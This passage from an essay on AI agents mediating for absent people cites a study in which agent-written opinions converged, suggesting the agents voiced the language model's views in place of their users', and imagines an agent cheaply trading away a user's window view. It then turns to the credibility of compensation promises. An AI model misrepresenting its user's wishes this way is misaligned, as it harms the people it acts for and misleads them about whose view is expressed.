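An agent also has to know what its user wants. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, built a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions from them. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still,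 the agents may have been giving the language model's opinion instead of their users'. An agent that did this might sell the view from its user's kitchen window cheaply because most people wouldn't mind losing it. Users can correct what their agents write, but this helps only if they read it.

Finally, the losers need to believe they will get what the winners promised. This is easy if the company pays the households before construction starts. It is much harder when a government promises coal miners 20 years of income in return for closing their mine, because the next parliament can cancel the payments. AI agents could write the contract in seconds and check every payment, but the miners would still depend on courts that can make the government pay.

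Compensation also works only for things people are willing to trade. A household may accept $10,000 for a spoiled view, but someone who believes the death penalty is murder won't take money to support it. A good mediator might help that person and a supporter of the death penalty understand each other better, but they would probably still have to settle the law by voting.
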